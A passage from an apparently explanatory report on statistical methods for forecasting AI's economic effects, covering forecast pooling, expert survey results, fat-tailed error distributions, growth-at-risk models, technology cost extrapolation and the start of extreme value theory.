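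If the forecasters are overconfident, the linear pool does better instead. Suppose each states a variance of 1 instead of 2. Percentile averaging then gives 1, which is too narrow, while the linear pool gives 1.5 on average, which is correct. Gneiting and Ranjan give this as one reason the linear pool has done well in practice.

The evidence on accuracy is also divided. Taylor and Meng report that Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) found support for percentile averaging in surveys of professional macroeconomic forecasters. Roger Cooke and co-authors found the linear pool noticeably more accurate in studies of expert judgement, where many experts state ranges that are too narrow. Results for electricity prices are mixed. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two methods, which averages along a sloping line and uses past performance to choose the slope. This isn't possible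 for AI growth forecasts for the 2040s, which have no past performance to use.

The better way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they share a view of the economy and differ only because they are guessing at the numbers, averaging their percentiles cancels some of the error. If one expects AI to automate research and another expects it to remain an office tool, averaging their percentiles describes a world that neither expects. The linear pool, which averages their probabilities for each outcome, keeps both possibilities, so it is the safer choice for estimating the chance of an extreme outcome.

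### The survey's two sets of results

Karger and colleagues used a version of each method. For their main results, they used the median percentiles. They say that taking medians reduces noise, and they cite Lichtendahl and his co-authors for evidence that it may also be more accurate. To show disagreement, they pooled the distributions fitted to each person's answers. They caution that the pool represents the full range of expert views and is not designed to be calibrated.

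The choice greatly affects the upper tail. The table shows the probability of growth above 10% in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, first from a normal curve through each group's median 10th and 90th percentiles and then from the survey's pooled distributions.

| Group | Normal through the median percentiles | Pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 6.2% | 10.4% |
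| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| General public | 0.2% | 7.4% |

For economists, the two methods give the same 4.4% chance that growth falls below zero. The economists disagree mostly about how high growth might go, and a median largely hides that disagreement. If fewer than half of a panel expect very high growth, the median is the same whether that minority expects 12% or 50%.

A quarter of the economists had a 90th percentile of 10% or higher, so each of them gave at least a one-in-ten chance of growth at or above 10%. The probability of such growth in an equally weighted pool must therefore be at least 2.5%, five times the figure from the normal curve, whatever curves the analyst fits.

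### The cap on extreme forecasts

Karger and colleagues also winsorised the forecasts, replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit itself, so that a few outliers would not dominate the pooled variance. They capped growth at 10% and set a floor of 45% for labour force participation. They report that the 90th percentile of the AI experts' pool reaches the growth cap for both 2030 and 2050. Their plotted results agree for 2050 under rapid progress, with 10.4% of the probability above the cap, but show only 3.5% above it for 2030.

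Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) reports a forecast that would lose nearly all its spread under such a cap. The blogger's median, mentioned earlier, was 32% a year, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th of 85%. These answers come from the February 2026 panel because the blogger had no record of those given in the main survey. Even the 10th percentile is above the cap, so winsorising would put at least 90% of the forecast's probability on exactly 10%.

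The cap can greatly narrow a panel's pooled distribution. In a hypothetical panel, 34 forecasters all have the normal distribution with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 2.34 points, and one has the blogger's forecast, approximated by a lognormal distribution. The cap reduces the pool's standard deviation from 9.5 points to 2.5, and the share of its variance due to disagreement between forecasters from 44% to 15%. It also removes all information about higher thresholds. The uncapped pool gives a chance of at least 1.4% that growth exceeds 30%, but that chance can't be estimated from the capped pool.

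The cap is defensible if the aim is to describe what most respondents think. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so one careless entry can dominate it. Some respondents also meant their extreme numbers symbolically. Bayesian Investor quotes an economist who entered 20% growth for "material utopia for all" and added that such numbers become "somewhat meaningless". An analyst who wants the probability of extreme growth should use the uncapped answers, and can report the result with and without the most extreme forecaster.

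### Splitting the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues used the capped pool to ask whether forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress or about how a given level of progress would affect the economy. Cunningham had argued that the disagreement was mostly about AI progress.

Because the survey had no outer percentiles for slow or moderate progress alone, the researchers worked backwards to a distribution for the two combined. If p is a respondent's probability of rapid progress, and the subscripts U, R and S stand for the unconditional, rapid, and slow or moderate forecasts, then

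μ_S = (μ_U − pμ_R) / (1 − p)

σ_S² = (σ_U² − pσ_R² − p(1 − p)(μ_R − μ_S)²) / (1 − p).

For example, the economists' median outer percentiles for 2045–2049 imply an unconditional normal distribution with a mean of 2.7% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Under rapid progress, the mean is 4.0% and the standard deviation is 2.34 points. If p, the probability of rapid progress, is 14%, the slow or moderate scenario has a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

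For some respondents, this gives the impossible negative variance described earlier. The paper's text says 11% to 21% of economists' cases are incoherent in this way, depending on the question and year, though its table of dropped cases lists about 6% to 16%. Under the formula, forecasts are most likely to fail if they give rapid progress a high probability, or if the outcomes they predict under it are very uncertain or very different from those under the alternative. Dropping these forecasts therefore tends to remove the people for whom the scenario matters most.

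Pooling in layers means drawing a scenario, then a forecaster, and then an outcome from that forecaster's distribution for that scenario. Within each scenario, forecasters who think it more likely have a higher chance of being drawn. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the outcome into four parts.

The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both forecasters' growth distributions have standard deviations of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

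A and B give rapid progress an average probability of 25%. The pooled mean is 7.6% under rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise. A counts four times as much as B in the rapid-progress mean. The gap between the two means is 5.36 percentage points, or 28.7 when squared. The table shows the calculations for this example and the survey's results for economists' growth forecasts.

| Source of variance | Calculation in the example | Share in the example | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
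|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.47 | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 = 0.19 | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | average of p(1 − p) × 28.7 = 4.74 | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress | variance of p × 28.7 = 0.65 | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

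Unlike the invented forecasters, who mostly disagree about the chance of rapid progress, the economists mostly disagree about its effects. In their forecasts for 2030, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about the scenario's probability. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that the main dispute is about economic effects. They also conclude that each forecaster's own uncertainty is much larger than the disagreement between forecasters. This second conclusion holds less well for labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios makes up 40% of the variance for economists and 62% for AI experts.

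### Does the conclusion depend on the method?

Assuming a normal curve probably makes little difference to the comparison between the two kinds of disagreement. Both depend on the forecasters' means and scenario probabilities, and a Student-t curve through the same outer percentiles has the same mean as the normal. But with 3 degrees of freedom, its variance is 84% larger, which would increase the share due to individual uncertainty. With 2 or fewer, the variance is infinite and the decomposition can't be calculated. Skewed curves would also change the means, mostly for forecasters with lopsided answers.

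The 10% cap matters more because it limits the gap between the scenarios' means. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress contributes the variance of that probability multiplied by the square of the gap. Judging by the quartiles, economists' probabilities have a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, or 0.1. With a gap of 1.5 points, the contribution is 0.1² × 1.5², or about 0.02, out of a total variance of 4.7 for 2050. With a gap of 20 points, which the cap rules out, it would be 4.

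Removing the cap would also increase disagreement about effects, because people who expect explosive growth under rapid progress could then give forecasts much further from their colleagues'. Economists would therefore probably still disagree more about the effects of AI than about its pace. The finding that individual uncertainty far exceeds disagreement is less secure, as the panel with one extreme forecaster shows.

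The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may still expect very different systems in 2045, and the method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, but think the effect was limited because respondents made broadly similar assumptions in their written reasons. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts this for early 2030 but argues that the assumptions diverge widely for later years. He or she also doubts that capabilities and adoption can be separated that far ahead, since capable AI could run new companies and so speed up its own adoption. The result for 2050 is therefore weaker evidence against Cunningham than the result for 2030.

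Variance is also a poor guide to which scenario produces extreme outcomes. In economists' growth forecasts for 2050, uncertainty and disagreement within the rapid scenario make up about 17% of the total variance, and differences between scenarios add another 5%. Yet the rapid scenario accounts for nearly all the chance of growth above 8% in the mixture at the start of this section.

### Scenarios with and without probabilities

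Many institutions describe scenarios without saying how likely they are. In December 2026 the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, forecast world growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. According to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026), it also estimated that a stock market slump, combined with higher financial risk premia (the extra return investors demand for taking risks) and high energy prices, could cut growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. The slump could follow if AI investments disappoint, but the news reports give no probability for it. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said the warning was not a prediction for the next year (Common Dreams, 2026).

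Growth might be about 2.6% in 2027 if all the shocks in this scenario occur, but the scenario needs a probability weight before it can be included in a mixture. Multiplying separate guesses for each shock could give a misleading weight. With a 20% chance for each of the three shocks, the chance of all three would be 0.8% if they were independent and 20% if they always occurred together. Scarpetta's remark that "These risks could compound", quoted in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026), suggests that treating them as independent would be a mistake.

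Readers can also mistake the outer scenarios for limits on what could happen. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* uses four pathways to put "bounds" around the question, with the combined output of the G7 economies in 2060 ranging from 4% lower to 8% higher. A gain of 8% over 34 years adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year. The economists in the survey expected a much larger effect from rapid progress, and their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was one percentage point higher under that scenario than their unconditional forecast. Because the pathways have no weights, the outer two can't be read as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a distribution or as its limits.

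Moody's Analytics, an economic forecasting firm, modelled four paths for AI and the economy over the next decade. A summary by a news aggregator, AllMind's *Top economists says companies are close to a 'Cortes moment' on AI*, gives the weights that its chief economist, Mark Zandi, attached to four scenarios:

- 40% for a smooth rise in productivity
- 25% for a market correction triggered by AI
- 20% for an upheaval in jobs
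- 15% for a boom like that of the 1990s.

To calculate a probability from the weights, a reader must also choose a distribution for each scenario. Suppose the chance that the economy shrinks in a given year is 50% in the correction, 20% in the jobs upheaval and 5% in the other two. The overall chance is then about 19%. If the chance in the correction is 30% instead, the overall chance falls to 14%. The weights constrain the probability of extreme growth even less. If only the boom could produce growth above 10%, the probability of such growth could be anything from zero to 15%, depending on the tail assumed for the boom.

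## Estimating and testing error distributions on past forecasts

A forecaster with a long record can estimate an error distribution from the gaps between past forecasts and outcomes, instead of relying on stated percentiles. Long records exist for economic growth and the cost of many technologies. Forecasters can use them to estimate the distribution's width fairly well, but its far tail much less reliably.

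### Ranges built from past errors

The US Federal Reserve publishes a range of this kind with its economic projections. The range extends on either side of the projection by the root mean squared error of private and government forecasts from the previous 20 years. The Fed says the outcome has about a 70% chance of falling within it, close to the 68% for a normal distribution. If errors followed a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the range would contain 82% of outcomes. An official who only counted how often outcomes fell inside it might then think it too wide, even though very large errors would be more common than under a normal distribution.

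The Bank of England's fan charts used the two-piece normal described earlier. Past errors gave the starting width, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee adjusted the width and skew to reflect its view of current risks.

Ranges like these depend heavily on which years are in the record. Suppose the errors in 19 years have a mean square of 1, measured in percentage points, and the error in one crisis year is 6 points. The root mean squared error is √(55/20), or 1.66 points. When a year with a 1-point error replaces the crisis year in the 20-year window, the range shrinks by 40%, although another crisis may be no less likely.

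A model's residuals, the gaps between its fitted values and the data used to fit it, are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that several studies found forecast ranges based on residuals to be too narrow.

### The shape of past growth rates

To find out whether growth itself is normal, Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini (2006), in *How Do Output Growth Rate Distributions Look Like?*, fitted a family of curves with a density proportional to

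exp(−|x − m|^b / (b·a^b)),

where m is the centre, a the scale and b the shape. When b is 2, the curve is normal. When b is 1, it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially.

For quarterly US GDP growth from 1947 to 2005, the estimated b was 1.18 (standard error 0.15), close to Laplace and far from normal. It rose only to 1.27 after the researchers removed outliers and the dependence of each quarter on the one before. They had no comparable GDP series for other countries, so they used monthly industrial production from 1975 to 1998. Across 12 other OECD members, b ranged from 0.81 in Denmark to 1.65 in Canada and was near 1 in most.

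A Laplace tail is much thicker than a normal one but isn't fat-tailed in the strict sense. With equal variances, the probability of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 0.7% under both the Laplace and the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. At ten standard deviations, it is about 1 in 2.8 million under the Laplace and 1 in 4,800 under the Student-t. A record of 235 quarters, such as the one for US GDP, contains too few large outcomes to distinguish between the two distributions.

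Fagiolo and colleagues also found thinner tails when they measured GDP growth over longer periods, up to six quarters. A curve fitted to quarterly growth may therefore have fatter tails than average growth over five years, the measure used in the AI survey by Karger and colleagues.

Thick tails can also come from normally distributed shocks whose variance changes over time. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail thickness, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution. If growth is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point in half of all quarters and 2 points in the other half, its overall kurtosis is 4.1. US GDP growth had a kurtosis of 4.3. Fagiolo and colleagues tested for changing variance and found no clear evidence of it, but many later forecasting models assume it.

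### Scores for density forecasts

Researchers test whether a differently shaped error distribution gives better forecasts by comparing density forecasts with outcomes over many quarters, because a single quarter can't show whether a density forecast is right or wrong.

The probability integral transform checks calibration. For each quarter, it gives the probability that the forecast assigned to outcomes at or below the actual one:

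u = F(y).

If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the forecast distributions are too narrow, and if they cluster at one end, the centre is wrong. Forecasts can produce an even spread without being useful. For example, a forecaster who issued the long-run distribution of growth every quarter would get an even spread.

The percentile score tests one part of the distribution. For a forecast q of the percentile at level α, it is

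2 · (1{y ≤ q} − α) · (q − y),

where 1{y ≤ q} is 1 if the outcome is at or below q and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast 5th percentile is −1% and growth is 3%, the score is 0.4. If growth is −4%, the score is 5.7. The penalty for each point below the forecast is 19 times the penalty for each point above it, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true 5th percentile.

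Averaging this score over all percentiles gives the continuous ranked probability score. A tail-weighted version puts more weight on low percentiles, for example by multiplying each score by (1 − α)². The weights depend on the percentile and not on what happened, because scoring only the quarters in which a recession occurred would reward anyone who always predicted one.

The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Forecasts with thin tails score very badly when a large error occurs. If errors are normal, a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance scores about 0.10 a quarter lower on average than the normal distribution. On a single error of five standard deviations, the Student-t would score 6.5 higher, enough to offset about 16 years of those small losses. A comparison based on log scores can therefore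 depend on whether the test period contains one crisis.

### Changing volatility and Student-t shocks

A stochastic volatility model lets the size of shocks drift over time. In its basic form,

y_t = forecast + √h_t · ε_t

ln h_t = φ · ln h_{t−1} + η_t,

where ε_t is a normal shock with a variance of 1, h_t is the current variance and η_t is a random change in its logarithm. When φ is close to 1, a volatile quarter tends to be followed by others. The forecast distribution widens during a crisis and narrows afterwards, although each shock is normal once its variance is known.

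If ε_t is instead a Student-t shock, the model allows a huge error in a single quarter without implying that the next quarter will be volatile too. *Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models* (Renzetti, 2023) combines Student-t shocks with stochastic volatility and also lets the skewness of the shocks change over time. In its model of US growth, tighter financial conditions skew the distribution towards low growth.

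### Growth-at-risk

Renzetti compared his models with growth-at-risk, a method that Tobias Adrian and co-authors popularised in 2019. It estimates how the lower tail of growth responds to current conditions, in three steps:

1. Estimate the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of future growth separately, each as a linear function of current growth and financial conditions. The coefficients are those that minimise the percentile score on past data.
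2. Choose the location, scale, skewness and degrees of freedom of a skewed Student-t distribution that bring it as close as possible to the four percentiles.
3. Use the fitted curve to calculate extreme percentiles or the average growth rate in the worst 5% of cases.

This method is attractive because it lets the lower percentiles fall in a credit crunch while the upper ones hardly move. In a normal distribution where only the variance changes, matching lower and upper percentiles move by the same amount in opposite directions.

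The table compares Renzetti's models with growth-at-risk in one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US growth from 1995 to 2019. A positive log-score gain or a ratio below 1 means his model did better.

| Model | Log-score gain | Tail-weighted score, ratio | 5th percentile score, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP equation, skewed normal shocks | 0.19 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| GDP equation, skewed Student-t shocks | 0.35 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
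| GDP and financial conditions modelled jointly, skewed normal shocks | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GDP and financial conditions modelled jointly, skewed Student-t shocks | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

The differences in tail accuracy are only a few per cent. Student-t shocks raised the log score in one pair of models and lowered it in the other, and they did not improve the 5th percentile score in either pair. Renzetti reports 24 comparisons, including scores not shown here. Two were statistically significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

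Simpler models can also forecast as well as growth-at-risk, or better. Renzetti cites Carriero and co-authors (2020), who found that a model with normal shocks and changing volatility predicted tail risks about as well as percentile regression. He also cites Brownlees and colleagues (2021), who got better forecasts of downside risk from GARCH models, in which each period's variance depends on recent squared errors.

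The first two steps of growth-at-risk can also conflict. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025) prove in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* that the steps are consistent only if the tail index is the same in all conditions. Suppose the index were 6 in calm conditions and 3 in a crisis. Far enough into the tail, the crisis percentile would be much larger than the calm one. Because the first step makes percentiles linear in conditions, the percentile halfway between calm and crisis would be the average of the two. The crisis percentile would dominate that average, so the halfway index would also be 3. The index therefore can't change gradually with conditions, yet the second step fits a new one every quarter.

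Their alternative fits a Pareto tail directly to outcomes beyond a threshold, and lets the tail index depend on conditions x through

α(x) = exp(x′β),

where β is a set of coefficients estimated from the data. To see how much the index matters, suppose median growth is 3% and there is a 10% chance of growth below −1.73%, the typical threshold in their study. With an index of 6, the 1st percentile is −3.9%. With an index of 3 it is −7.2%, and with an index of 2 it is −12.0%.

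Adrian and colleagues tested both methods on year-ahead forecasts of US growth for 488 quarters from 1895 to 2016, using only earlier data for each. About 24 outcomes should have fallen below the 5th percentile and 24 above the 95th. The older method had 16 in one tail and 11 in the other, while the new one had 26 and 22. The paper's text and table differ on which tail had which count. The older method's ranges were too wide, especially after 1945, when growth became steadier.

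The counts are weaker evidence for the new method than they appear. If the forecasts were independent, a correct method's count would have a standard deviation of 4.8, and 11 would be almost three standard deviations too low. But the forecasts overlap, because each looks a year ahead and a new one is made every quarter. If breaches came in blocks of four, the standard deviation would be 9.6 and a count of 11 would be unremarkable. The paper acknowledges the overlap and presents the counts as descriptive. The test also concerns 5% events, so it provides little evidence about whether the fitted index is right at 1%.

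### Non-parametric shocks

A Dirichlet process mixture models the distribution of the shocks as a weighted sum of normal distributions, with the number needed estimated from the data, so forecasters don't have to choose a specific formula for the shocks in advance. The weights are the lengths of pieces broken from a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, the second is a random fraction of what remains, and so on, so a few distributions usually get most of the weight.

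*Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (Huber and Koop, 2023) puts such a mixture into a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each of several economic variables from the recent values of all of them. It also adds a second shock with smoothly changing volatility, so that the mixture can handle sudden jumps and the second shock gradual changes. Without the mixture, a volatility model may adapt too slowly to a large shock and then keep its forecasts too wide after the shock has faded.

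A version of the model without time-varying volatility, fitted to US quarterly data from 1960 to early 2022, ended up with four normal distributions. One covered most ordinary quarters, another covered volatile periods such as the early 1970s, the years around 1980 and the financial crisis, and the other two applied only to the pandemic. The shape of the tail therefore came from a few quarters, and the model could fit the pandemic's distributions only after the pandemic had begun.

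Huber and Koop tested forecasts from 1977 to early 2022. The next table compares GDP growth forecasts from mixture and normal versions of their small (4-variable) and medium (7-variable) models, all with changing volatility. Figures are relative to a large (28-variable) normal model, so a positive log-score gain or a ratio below 1 is an improvement on that model.

| Model and horizon | Log-score gain: mixture, normal | 10th percentile score: mixture, normal | 90th percentile score: mixture, normal |
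|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one quarter | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.83, 0.88 |
| Medium, one quarter | 0.04, 0.28 | 0.94, 0.91 | 1.02, 0.86 |
| Small, one year | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.84 |
| Medium, one year | 0.22, −0.04 | 0.89, 0.86 | 0.94, 0.84 |

The mixture slightly improved the tail scores of the small model but worsened those of the medium one. The normal version had the better log score in three of the four rows, and also at both horizons for the large model, which isn't in the table.

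For unemployment, the log score and the 10th percentile score rank the models in opposite order. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts, the medium mixture model's log score was 0.98 higher than the large normal model's, while the medium normal model's was 0.27 lower. But the medium mixture's 10th percentile score was 46% worse than the large normal model's, and the medium normal model's was 6% better. A few extreme quarters probably explain much of this. Huber and Koop report that the overall advantage of their mixture models came largely from the financial crisis and the pandemic, and that in calm periods only the small mixture beat the large normal model.

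For GDP growth, the mixture did not consistently improve tail accuracy over normal shocks with changing volatility. Changing volatility didn't consistently help either. Compared with constant volatility, it worsened the normal models' 10th percentile scores at all three sizes and both horizons. It improved their 90th percentile scores one quarter ahead but worsened them one year ahead. Someone who needs to prepare for sudden breaks still has reason to use a mixture or Student-t shocks, because they help in rare quarters and an average score may not reflect that benefit.

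### Too few extreme quarters

All these tests lose power in the far tail. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 1% chance in each of 160 quarters, or 40 years. If the quarters are independent, the chance that the event never occurs is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 20%. A record without the event is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster was too pessimistic.

Forecasts that understate the chance of an event are also hard to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a test would reject the 1% forecast only after five or more events. If the true chance were 3% a quarter, it would do so only about half the time. Renzetti's test period had 100 quarters, so even his 5th percentile scores depended on roughly five outcomes.

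Weighting the score towards the tail doesn't solve the shortage of tail observations, since it gives more influence to the same few. Pooling many countries or technologies can help more, provided the same events don't drive all their errors.

### Errors in technology forecasts

Farmer and Lafond pooled data in this way to test forecasts of technology costs. They used yearly records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each past year where it was possible, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes and used it to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

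Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk around a trend:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t,

where μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead makes an error with variance

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which recurs in every future year. With five years of data, trend error makes up 17% of the variance one year ahead, half of it at five years and 80% at 20 years. Since the forecaster must also estimate K, the error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, as derived earlier.

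The squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts but were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. They replaced n_t with v_t + θv_{t−1}, so that part of each shock carries over to the next year, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. Over a long period, this multiplies the variance of the accumulated shocks by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or about 1.9.

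Fat-tailed shocks explained the errors less well. In simulated random walks with Student-t shocks (3 and 7 degrees of freedom), average squared errors rose mostly at short horizons, but the observed errors were also too large at long horizons.

The paper's forecast for solar panels shows how much each source of error contributes. Costs had been falling by about 10% a year, yearly shocks to log cost had a standard deviation of 0.15, and the trend estimate rested on 33 yearly changes. The table uses the model to calculate the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

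| Sources of error included | Chance of a higher cost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Independent yearly shocks | 0.3% |
| Independent shocks and trend uncertainty | 1.3% |
| Correlated shocks and trend uncertainty | 5% |

The probability of this surprising outcome rises more than fifteenfold, even though the shocks are normal in all three forecasts.

The study has some weaknesses as a guide to other technologies. The 53 technologies were selected from 66 because their costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, which nobody could have known at the start. Nuclear power, whose cost had risen, was excluded. The value of θ was also chosen to match the errors. Estimates of θ from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, so some of what is modelled as correlated shocks could instead be changes in the trends.

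The result about fat tails also concerns average squared errors, not the probability of an extreme error. When many independent shocks add up, the centre of the sum's distribution approaches a normal curve, but its far tail can still depend on a single very large shock. The sum of 20 Student-t shocks with 3 degrees of freedom has about a 0.05% chance of being more than five standard deviations above its mean. This is lower than the 0.16% chance for a single shock, but still more than a thousand times the chance under a normal distribution.

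### Extrapolating AI trends

Many AI forecasts extend a trend from a few years of data, so error in the estimated trend should be a central concern. Suppose some measure of AI capability has doubled each year on average for five years, and yearly shocks to its logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.3, similar to Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors (0.24) and hard disks (0.32). The central forecast is a 32-fold increase over the next five years.

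If the forecaster knew the trend and the size of the shocks exactly, an 80% range would run from 14-fold to 76-fold. Estimating both from five yearly changes widens it to between 7-fold and 137-fold. With θ = 0.63, it becomes roughly 5-fold to 205-fold. (The formula for correlated shocks is only approximate with so few data points.)

Measuring progress more often over the same five years would do little to narrow the range, because in this model the estimated trend depends only on the first and last observations. Testing a new AI system every month gives a better estimate of volatility, but a better estimate of the trend requires more years of data.

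Volatility may also be higher for AI than for technologies that improve more slowly. Farmer and Lafond found that, across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster had larger shocks, and a straight line through the data explained 87% of the variation in shock size. A typical error range from the chemical industry would therefore probably be too narrow for AI.

The comparison is limited because the study covers costs, which can fall by the same percentage for decades, while a test score can't exceed 100%. A trend in scores that looks exponential at 5% can't continue to 95%. Forecasters can transform the score so that it has no upper or lower bound, or forecast another measure, such as the cost of completing a task.

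### The record of AI capability forecasts

Short-term forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes. For example, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, and a model reached 33%.

The central forecast was clearly too low, but whether the error distribution was wrong depends on the experts' outer percentiles. Suppose an expert gave a median of 14% and a 90th percentile of 25%. We can fit a normal curve to the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. This curve would give a 2.4% chance of a score above 33%, and a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, fitted the same way, would give 4.3%. If the 90th percentile were 40% instead, the normal curve would give a 16% chance, and the result would be only a mild surprise.

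This expert's forecast would look badly calibrated only if such surprises were common across many questions. AI benchmarks provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because one advance in training methods can raise scores on all of them. If ten questions were independent and their 90th percentiles were correctly stated, four or more outcomes would exceed those percentiles 1.3% of the time. If one common factor determined all ten outcomes, all ten would exceed them together 10% of the time.

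A fair test also has to include every question the forecasters answered, since people are more likely to discuss a striking miss than an accurate forecast. If most outcomes then fell above the median, the best correction would be to raise the central forecast. Fattening both tails would add probability to high scores, but also to low scores for which there was no evidence.

### A record without transformative AI

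The main problem with forecasts of AI's economic impact is that past forecast errors all come from economies that AI had not transformed. Better benchmark data won't solve this problem. The US record from 1893 to 2016 includes two world wars, the Great Depression and the 2008 financial crisis, but no period in which machines could do most human work.

In the GDP data used by Fagiolo and colleagues, growth averaged 0.84% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points. If quarters were independent, five-year average growth would have a mean of about 3.4% a year and a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. An average above 10% would then be more than seven standard deviations above the mean, so far outside past experience that its estimated probability would depend almost entirely on the choice of distribution.

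Counting years without a transformation doesn't give a reliable probability either. If each of those 124 years had the same independent chance of starting one, the absence of any would rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual chance above about 2.4%. But people who expect a transformation think AI has raised the chance since 1893, and the count can't test that claim.

Past forecast errors are still useful for scenarios in which AI changes the economy gradually. Forecasters can use them to estimate the spread of growth within those scenarios and how quickly uncertainty should increase with the horizon. The probability of a transformation has to come from another source, such as the scenario weights in a mixture.

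## Fitting the tail of a record of losses or deaths

Records of past harm can contain many more extreme events than records of economic growth. Insurers hold thousands of claims for cyberattacks, and historians have estimated deaths in conflicts over six centuries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate from such records. An analyst works through six steps:

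1. Define an event and choose a unit of harm.
2. Allow for events missing from the record.
3. Choose a threshold and fit a curve to the losses above it.
4. Estimate the tail index.
5. Compare the fit with other curves.
6. Extrapolate to sizes that nobody has yet observed.

### Events, units and missing records

Whether a record of losses shows a fat tail can depend on how it defines an event. Suppose a flaw in a widely used AI model costs each of a thousand companies $1 million. If an insurer records each claim separately, its data will show a thousand ordinary losses instead of one loss of $1 billion. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned of simultaneous losses of this kind, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

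The tail index also depends on the unit in which harm is measured. If the number of records stolen in a data breach has index a, and the cost is proportional to that number raised to the power b, the cost has index a/b. For example, if a is 0.7 and the cost grows with the square root of the number of records, the cost has index 1.4, so its mean is finite even though the mean number of records is infinite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) cites research that supports a power relationship between records and cost, but notes that researchers still disagree about it.

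Missing events have little effect on the estimated index if small and large events are equally likely to go unreported, but large ones are usually easier to notice. If the chance that an event is reported is proportional to its size to the power c, the index in the record is lower than the true index by c. For example, if a loss a thousand times larger is ten times more likely to be reported, c is 1/3, and a true index of 1.1 appears as about 0.77.

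Analysts can reduce this bias by studying only sizes at which nearly every event becomes public. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, kept only breaches of more than 50,000 records. These breaches made up less than 10% of the events but more than 99% of the stolen records. But the researchers had to leave out almost 40% of the breaches in their databases because their sizes were unknown.

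Insurance claims data understate the largest losses because a policy stops paying at its limit. A $5 billion loss may appear as a payout of a few hundred million dollars, which makes the tail look thinner than it is.

### The generalised Pareto distribution and the Hill estimator

A curve fitted to a whole record mostly describes small losses, because there are so many of them. Extreme value theory uses only the losses above a high threshold u. For most familiar distributions, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, those losses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

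P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

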